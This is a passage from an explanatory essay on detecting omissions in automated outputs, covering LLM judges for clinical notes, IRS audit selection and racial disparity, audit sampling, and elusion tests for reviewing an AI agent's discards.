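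The pipeline may do well partly because it resembles the way the team built the benchmark. Both extract facts from a transcript and check them against a note, and both use the same model for the extraction. The researchers reply that a cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored about as well in paired discrimination. That is good evidence that listing facts helps in general, but the pipeline's low false alarm rate may still depend partly on the team having corrected the clean notes against very similar lists. The researchers also report that a physician agreed with the pipeline in all ten of the disagreements they sampled between it and an ordinary judge. The physician, Fox, didn't know which judge had given which answer, but had designed the study.

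### The two methods on 1,000 notes

On the full benchmark, the pipeline detected 24.6% of notes with an omission at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The single prompt detected 36.9% at 6.2%. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 have an omission:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 74 | 111 |
| False alarms | 19 | 43 |
| Missed notes | 226 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |
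| Cost, at the study's prices | $450 | $46 |

Switching from the pipeline to the single prompt catches 37 more notes with omissions but also produces 24 more false alarms. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which the clinician can check in seconds, while the prompt gives only a score below 10, so someone has to reread the note against the transcript. Both methods miss most of the notes with an omission. Of the 846 notes that the single prompt would pass, 189 (22%) would have an omission, compared with 30% of notes before any check.

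These numbers only illustrate the benchmark rates, which did not hold for real products. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, rates that would give the imaginary clinic 255 correct flags and 309 false alarms. The rates seem to differ from the benchmark's because real notes are less complete than its clean ones, and the pipeline judged about twice as many facts absent from them. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the strict audit did not record.

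A clinic would need to set the threshold using its own notes. When the researchers lowered the prompt's threshold from 10 to 8, the prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes without omissions. They didn't try to adjust the pipeline the same way.

Both methods also rarely catch the removal of a fact's main statement when the note repeats the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the prompt flagged 4. Such a note could still be deficient even though it contains the fact, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases that the team built. An allergy might be missing from the allergy list and appear only in the account of an old illness, where a doctor who is about to prescribe may not look.

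The pipeline is also poor at finding invented content, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove a true one. A clinic that used it would also need an ordinary judge.

### An earlier salience judgment

An ordinary judge has to decide in one reading what matters and whether it is missing. Fact-by-fact checking separates these tasks. One step lists the facts that matter, and the checker then looks for each one in the note. If the list omits the clindamycin allergy, no later step will look for it. If the grading step labels the allergy as merely supporting, the pipeline will not flag the note even if the checker finds the allergy missing.

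A clinician can inspect the written list and add to it. The model also writes the list before seeing the note, so the scribe's choices can't influence it. But the list can have blind spots too, especially if the model that writes it favors the same facts as the scribe. The evidence on completeness is encouraging, though limited. The researchers scripted 27 consultations and listed the facts in each, and extraction recovered 646 of the 650. Recordings of spoken consultations were harder, and 19 of the first 57 fact sheets had serious problems, partly because the model turned garbled speech into confidently stated facts. Corrections to the prompt, the input and the editing rules reduced that number to 4.

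Asgari and colleagues found that a scribe can omit more when it writes from a list of facts. In one experiment, a model first broke the transcript into concise facts and then wrote the note from them. Across 25 notes, major omissions rose from 24 with an earlier prompt to 47, and minor ones rose from 114 to 188. A scribe that works from an incomplete list creates errors instead of just missing some, as a checker would. Telling the scribe what mattered worked better. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 with a revised prompt that, among other changes, asked for allergy status, exact quantities and important negative findings.

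The severity grades matter as much as the list. When the researchers set the pipeline to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. Good notes often leave out supporting facts, so the pipeline must reliably distinguish them from critical ones.

#### Agreement about severity

Models didn't agree about severity at first. Two successive models from one family graded the same 171 items and gave the same grade 66% of the time. That sounds reasonable, but two graders who both call most things critical will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

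κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa of 0.18 implies that chance would have produced about 59% agreement, since (0.66 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) is roughly 0.18.

The researchers then wrote a rubric that classifies a fact as critical if getting it wrong could change what a clinician does or remove a safety net, supporting if getting it wrong would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. The rubric probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the models and the items had also changed. On the original kind of comparison, which was harder, kappa with the rubric was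 0.50 to 0.56.

Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric made models grade more severely, and one family's share of critical grades rose from 51% to 64%. Fox graded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, without seeing the pipeline's grades, and judged only one critical. After a second look with more context, Fox judged six critical. An outside clinician who applied the rubric to 12 errors from the scribe audit matched its grades on 9 and was one grade away on the other 3. Writing a rubric makes an implicit salience judgment explicit, so people can dispute it, but someone still has to decide what the rubric says.

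### Physicians as checkers

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites another 2025 study led by Biro, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. These results don't support Biro's argument that omissions are harder to spot. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, whereas the AI judges missed omissions in particular. This comparison is only suggestive, because reviewing a message to a patient is a different task from checking a consultation note.

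Human accuracy in other studies depends heavily on how easy the task is. In one study that the team cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025), two surgeons labeled summaries of French hospital reports as complete or incomplete and were right 95% of the time. But the incomplete summaries came from reports with about half of their sentences removed, which is much easier to notice than one missing allergy.

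### Studies more favourable to LLM judges

Some studies find LLM judges adequate, but mostly at other tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded answers to medical questions. Its agreement with physicians had a kappa of 0.694, compared with a physician benchmark of 0.709. The model had to decide whether each answer was correct, so it was given the content it had to judge. Fox and colleagues cite a similar result for hospital summaries, where an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in a summary. Neither result shows how well AI judges detect omissions from a summary.

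Results on omissions are less favourable. In Oukelmoun's test, judges based on GPT-4, now an old model, caught 99% of the incomplete summaries, but about a third of their flags were wrong. A small program that compared the meanings of words in the report and the summary did better overall, with 88% recall and 93% precision. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mentions a study of mental-health chatbots in which, contrary to the usual pattern, the judges did better on omissions than on invented content, though that study used a different task and measure.

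The strongest evidence for a simple judge may be the team's own test of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a list of facts, Gemini detected 19.9% of notes with an omission at a false alarm rate of 2.1%, close to the pipeline's 24.6% at 2.7% with the weaker checker. On the held-out notes, using Gemini as the pipeline's checker raised detection from 16.5% to 22.1% at the same false alarm rate. Fact-by-fact checking still helped, but less than it had helped the GPT-family judge, and a stronger model might narrow the difference further.

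## US tax audits and random samples of what was not selected

The best checks on clinical notes began with a list of the facts that mattered, so every later step missed any fact that was not on the list. Random sampling does not need such a list. A reviewer draws items at random from those a system did not select, examines them carefully and counts how many it should have selected. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random samples to check tax returns, and lawyers use them to check document searches.

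### Learning only from what was selected

Suppose a tax agency's model predicts errors in 12% of type A returns and 8% of type B returns. The agency can't audit every return, so it audits only type A, finds errors in 12% of them and concludes that the model is accurate. The true rate for type B could be 20%, but the agency wouldn't know because it doesn't audit those returns. Retraining can make this worse if the agency counts unaudited returns as error-free, because the model's estimate for type B then falls towards zero and the agency becomes even less likely to audit one.

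Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an analyst learns the right answer only for the items the system selected. The manager with 200 contracts has the same problem when checking only the clauses in the agent's report. If the manager's approval becomes training feedback, the agent gets better at reporting the kinds of risk it already reports.

### How the IRS chooses returns

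Most IRS audits are operational audits, in which the agency picks a return because it expects to find something wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes selection methods that range from simple rules to risk scores, though the IRS keeps the details confidential. Some programs rank returns by total expected noncompliance, and others look for one kind of error.

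The stated purpose of the Dependent Database, one of the narrower programs, is to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It selects about three quarters of the audited returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The program combines rules with risk scores, which draw on the return and on records such as birth certificates and custody decisions. No human examiner reviews its selections.

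The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail. It typically asks for proof of a few specific things, such as where a child lived, and disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. A missing reply is poor evidence that the claim was wrong, and Black taxpayers fail to reply more often than others. A model retrained on these outcomes could learn to target people who don't answer letters. An audit that only asks about a child also won't find unreported business income on the same return, so even an audited return can have unexamined errors.

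The National Research Program instead draws a stratified random sample, which includes returns that the ordinary methods would not have selected. The IRS divides taxpayers into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Examiners then check almost every line of each sampled return. The program audited about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year between 2010 and 2014, and it accounted for about 2% of the audits for tax year 2014.

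### Estimating a disparity without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues wanted to know whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from each taxpayer's first name (*F*), surname (*S*) and neighbourhood (*G*), using Bayes' rule:

Pr(*B* | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ Pr(*F* | *B*) × Pr(*S* | *B*) × Pr(*G* | *B*) × Pr(*B*)

*B* means that the taxpayer is Black, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The same calculation for non-Black taxpayers gives a second number, and dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that the taxpayer is Black. Suppose 12% of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood are respectively 4, 2 and 3 times as common among Black people as among others. The odds change from 12:88 to (12 × 4 × 2 × 3):88, or 288:88, so the probability is 77%. This method assumes that names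 and neighbourhoods are independent within each racial group, which is probably untrue, but a version that used only neighbourhoods gave similar results.

The researchers then estimated the difference in audit rates in two ways. The first counts each return partly in both groups:

*D* = Σ *b*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ *b*ᵢ − Σ (1 − *b*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *b*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is the probability that taxpayer *i* is Black, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The taxpayer in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability, and compares the line's values at 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods also reflect other causes of audits,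 such as low income. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers confirmed that both held among about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

Across 148 million returns for 2014, the first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a difference of 0.81 percentage points. The second gave a difference of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits its claimants heavily, but among claimants alone the ratio was still 2.9 to 4.4. Race was not an input to the automated selection, so the researchers looked for a cause in what the system was designed to find.

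### Replaying the selection with random audits

Ordinary audit results don't show what the IRS would have found on the returns it passed over, so Elzayn's team pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and treated the EITC claimants among them as a small population whose errors were all known. They could then use any selection rule to choose the top 1.45% of claimants' returns (the actual audit rate for claimants) and see whose returns were chosen and how much unreported tax those returns contained.

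The researchers compared ranking returns by the total amount of underreported tax with ranking them by the amount overclaimed in refundable credits. For each objective, an "oracle" rule used the true amount, which nobody could know in practice. A second rule used the predictions of a model that had largely the same information as the IRS. The actual audit rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for non-Black claimants.

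| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total underreporting, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Credit overclaims, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity. The largest underreporters among EITC claimants were disproportionately non-Black and had substantial business income, but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. A system that looks for overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because the credit has a maximum ($6,143 in 2014) and unreported income does not. It mostly selects returns that wrongly claim children. Those errors were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, possibly because the rules fit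 some family structures badly. Of the returns that the credit oracle selected, 80% had an error about a dependent and 27% had underreported business income. For the total-underreporting oracle, the figures were 27% and 86%.

The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. Perfect detection of credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, about 55% of the actual 1.96. With predictions instead of perfect knowledge, the gap rose to 1.75, so prediction errors probably matter too. One possible source of these errors is that birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm. But the data can't be the main cause, because a model trained on the same returns to predict total underreporting selected fewer Black taxpayers than others.

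These simulations use a stand-in for the IRS's confidential system, though it produced a similar disparity. The new objective would also be more expensive, because it would raise the share of EITC returns with substantial business income among those audited from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to conduct fewer audits at first.

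### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates. The agency was considering a switch from credit overclaims to broader tax issues. That September, the IRS (2023) reported that its own work confirmed the study's general findings, and it promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of refundable credits in fiscal year 2024. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was testing two alternative selection methods and committed to publishing the results. In 2024, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Werfel said the agency had "dramatically" reduced the number of these audits and changed how it selected them.

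Neither letter gives a new estimate of the disparity. Fewer credit audits would narrow the gap in percentage points, but if the IRS halved them for everyone, Black claimants would still be audited at about three times the rate of other claimants. That ratio would change only if the IRS changed how it selects returns, and it would then need new random audits to check what the changed system misses.

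### Random and judgmental samples

Financial auditors have more general terms for these problems. *AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. It distinguishes statistical sampling, which uses probability theory to measure uncertainty, from nonstatistical sampling, which relies on the auditor's judgment. In both cases the auditor should try to get a representative sample, so every item should have a chance of selection.

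The term judgmental sampling usually refers to something looser, where a reviewer picks items that seem worth checking. EDRM (2015) notes in a guide to sampling for legal document review that a computer can also pick the items. If the manager asks the agent to list the 50 discarded clauses it was least sure about, the list is a judgmental sample. Checking it may well reveal some mistakes, but the list depends on the same salience judgments as the original report, so it can't show how often the agent confidently discards something important.

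*AS 2315* also separates two sources of error. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion from the one that examining every item would support. A larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise an error in a document. An auditor can examine every item and still have this problem. (The PCAOB has amended its paragraph on nonsampling risk with effect from 15 December 2026.)

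The standard gives the example of an auditor looking for unrecorded sales. Sampling the recorded sales won't find them, so the auditor has to sample from another source, such as shipping documents. Likewise, to find what the agent left out, the manager has to sample from the folder, not from the agent's report.

### The elusion test

Lawyers searching collections that can run to millions of documents can badly misjudge how many of the relevant ones they have found. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Legal teams now often use an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents that the selection process set aside as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share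 of set-aside items that are actually relevant.

Suppose an agent has discarded 50,000 items, and a reviewer reads 1,500 of them and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the discarded items is relevant, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1500</sup> ≈ 0.002

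The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.2% of the discarded items, or 100, are misses. When a sample of *n* items contains no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. The size of the collection hardly affects the percentage, but it does affect the number of possible misses. With five million discarded documents, the same result would allow for 10,000.

Whether 100 misses is acceptable depends on how many relevant items the agent found. If it found 300, its recall is at least 300/400, or 75%. If it found 25, its recall could be as low as 25/125, or 20%. Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for the software company Relativity, warn that when relevant documents are rare, a review can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of them.

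A test of generative AI by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 illustrates this. *Results Are In*, by Redgrave's co-managing partner, Robert Keeling, describes how the firm applied two methods to about 45,000 documents, mostly irrelevant, from a public archive on opioid marketing. One method was Relativity's generative AI tool, and the other was a team of 24 reviewers guided by Relativity's older machine-learning software. Their elusion rates looked similar, at 1% for the AI tool and 3% for the team, even though the AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the team only 64%. The AI tool's precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39%. It took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours.

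### Misses outside the sampled pile

The team's software had reported a recall of 100%. It ranked the documents, gave reviewers the ones most likely to be relevant and learned from their decisions. Its elusion test sampled only documents it had never shown the reviewers, and none of those sampled was relevant. But the reviewers had wrongly rejected many documents they did see. An expert who read 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how either method had classified them, found 73 relevant ones. The team had identified about 47 of these, which gives the 64%. With so few relevant documents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, but recall was clearly far below 100%.

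The wrong rejections also became training examples, so this working system had the same feedback loop as the tax example. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that each mistake taught the software to rank similar documents lower, and that the standard check could not detect it.

The remedy is to sample every pile, including what was not selected. In the ACEDS article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, works through a hypothetical case with five million documents.

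| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes that the reviewers were always right. It gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Forrest's reviewers are unusually careless, since 40% of what they marked irrelevant was relevant. But the article also cites a 2024 comparison on real documents, in which a method based on elusion alone overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances.

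Courts have begun to require the fuller test, with samples from all three piles. Judges ordered it in lawsuits against Uber in 2024 and over insulin prices in 2025, rejecting proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone. Those cases involved older software. As of January 2026, no US authority had declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026).

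### Rare failures and imperfect reviewers

The same formula shows how many items someone must examine to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| True failure rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The first row matches an example in *AS 2315*, which allows an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items to conclude that the error rate is probably below 5%. The last row shows why random sampling is a poor way to look for very rare failures. If once in every 10,000 items an agent discards a clause that could bankrupt the company, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 items to be reasonably sure of seeing one case, and would still know little about what causes these failures.

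All of these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every miss. If the reviewer recognises only a share *s*, the upper bound after a clean sample becomes roughly 3/(*ns*). In the earlier example, a reviewer who spots half of the relevant items raises the bound from 100 to 200. A reviewer who catches about 30%, as the physicians did with planted omissions, raises it to about 330. If the reviewer and the agent share a blind spot, *s* is zero for that kind of item, and no sample of any size will reveal the misses.

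The expert in the Redgrave study re-examined 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI tool had marked relevant. After seeing the tool's reasons, he changed his mind about ten. Cameron calculates that he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, but notes that the tool's reasons may have misled him, since no second expert checked. Documents that both he and the tool had rejected were never re-examined, so the number of relevant ones they both missed is unknown.

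Reviewers who sample discards are also searching for rare targets, and people miss more targets when they are rare. One remedy would be to mix known relevant items into the sample without telling the reviewer which they are. If the reviewer catches 24 of 30, *s* is about 0.8 and the bound in the example rises to 0.25%, or 125 items. The planted items also make relevant items less rare in the sample. However, this estimate of *s* may be too high if the planted items are easier to spot than the relevant ones the agent missed.

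### Sampling more where harm would be worst

A simple random sample consists mostly of the most common kinds of items. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 discarded items come from the company's largest contracts, where a missed clause would cost the most. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include only about 60 of them. If none of the 60 proved relevant, the upper bound on the share of relevant items in that group would still be about 5%, or 100 items.

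The manager could instead take 750 items from the large contracts and 750 from the other 48,000. With a clean result, the bound for the large contracts would fall to about 0.4%, or 8 items, but the bound for the rest would rise from about 100 items to 192. This split is sensible if a miss in a large contract does much more damage than one elsewhere.

The manager then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the reviewer finds 6 relevant items among the 750 from large contracts and 1 among the other 750. Simply dividing 7 by 1,500 gives 0.47%, which would mean 233 misses. That is too high, because the sample contains far more items from large contracts than the pile does. The correct estimate scales up each group separately:

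Estimated misses = Σ *N*ₕ × (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ) = 2,000 × (6/750) + 48,000 × (1/750) = 16 + 64 = 80

*N*ₕ is the number of items in group *h*, *n*ₕ is the number sampled and *x*ₕ is the number of misses found. Each sampled item from a large contract represents 2,000/750, or about 2.7 items, while each of the other sampled items represents 64. Elzayn's team weighted the random tax audits for the same reason. Under *AS 2315*, auditors should project errors for each group and add up the results.

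Weighting removes the distortion, but the estimate is still uncertain because the single miss among the other contracts accounts for 64 of the 80 estimated misses. One more would have raised the total to 144. The method also fails if some group has no chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for items that nobody sampled.

Some items are important enough to examine every time. *AS 2315* has auditors examine every item for which they can't accept any sampling risk, and add the results to their estimate for the rest. A user's instructions to an agent are good candidates for this treatment. Yue's instruction to wait was one message in a history full of emails, so a random sample of what compaction removed would probably have missed it. A user writes few messages compared with the material an agent reads, so comparing each one with the new summary would take little work.

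### Sampling an agent's discards

When an agent reads a large folder, the first step is to define what it discarded. Ordinary software can do this by listing every passage in the folder and removing those that the report used. The remainder includes anything the agent failed to open, underrated or left out while writing. The agent's own list of rejected passages isn't enough because it omits files the agent never opened, such as the 69 in the case reported by Fortune. If the manager samples unopened files separately from passages the agent read but didn't use, the manager can see where most of the losses occur.

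The software, not the agent, should then draw the sample. Reviewers should see discarded passages mixed with ones the agent kept, without labels. ACEDS lists reviewer bias as one reason for wrong estimates, since reviewers may know that a process has already rejected everything they are shown. The kept passages also provide an estimate of precision.

The IRS case suggests that reviewers should record everything important in a passage, not just whether it meets the agent's instructions. If the agent's task was to find financial risks, a reviewer who checks only for financial risks will confirm that it did well and never mention the safety clause. Examiners in the National Research Program checked nearly the whole return, so Elzayn and colleagues could later test an objective that the IRS wasn't using.

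At one minute per passage, reviewing a sample of 1,500 takes 25 hours, which is hard to justify for a single two-page report. A company that runs the same agent every week could review 30 passages a week and reach 1,500 after 50 weeks, much as the tax researchers pooled five years of audits. But the pooled result is an average over the whole period. If the company replaces the model halfway through, the earlier samples are weak evidence about how the new one performs.

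The company can use the misses it finds to improve the agent's instructions or training. These examples don't depend on the agent's choices, so using them helps break the feedback loop. The company then needs a fresh sample to measure the result, because an agent corrected on last month's misses will do well on those same passages.

Sampling works best when a reviewer can judge each item alone. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no decisions about single documents, and that no comparable answer key exists for a chronology or a summary. For example, one contract might let a supplier end deliveries with a month's notice, while another commits the company to a year of sales that depend on those deliveries. A reviewer who saw either clause alone could reasonably agree with the agent that it was unimportant.
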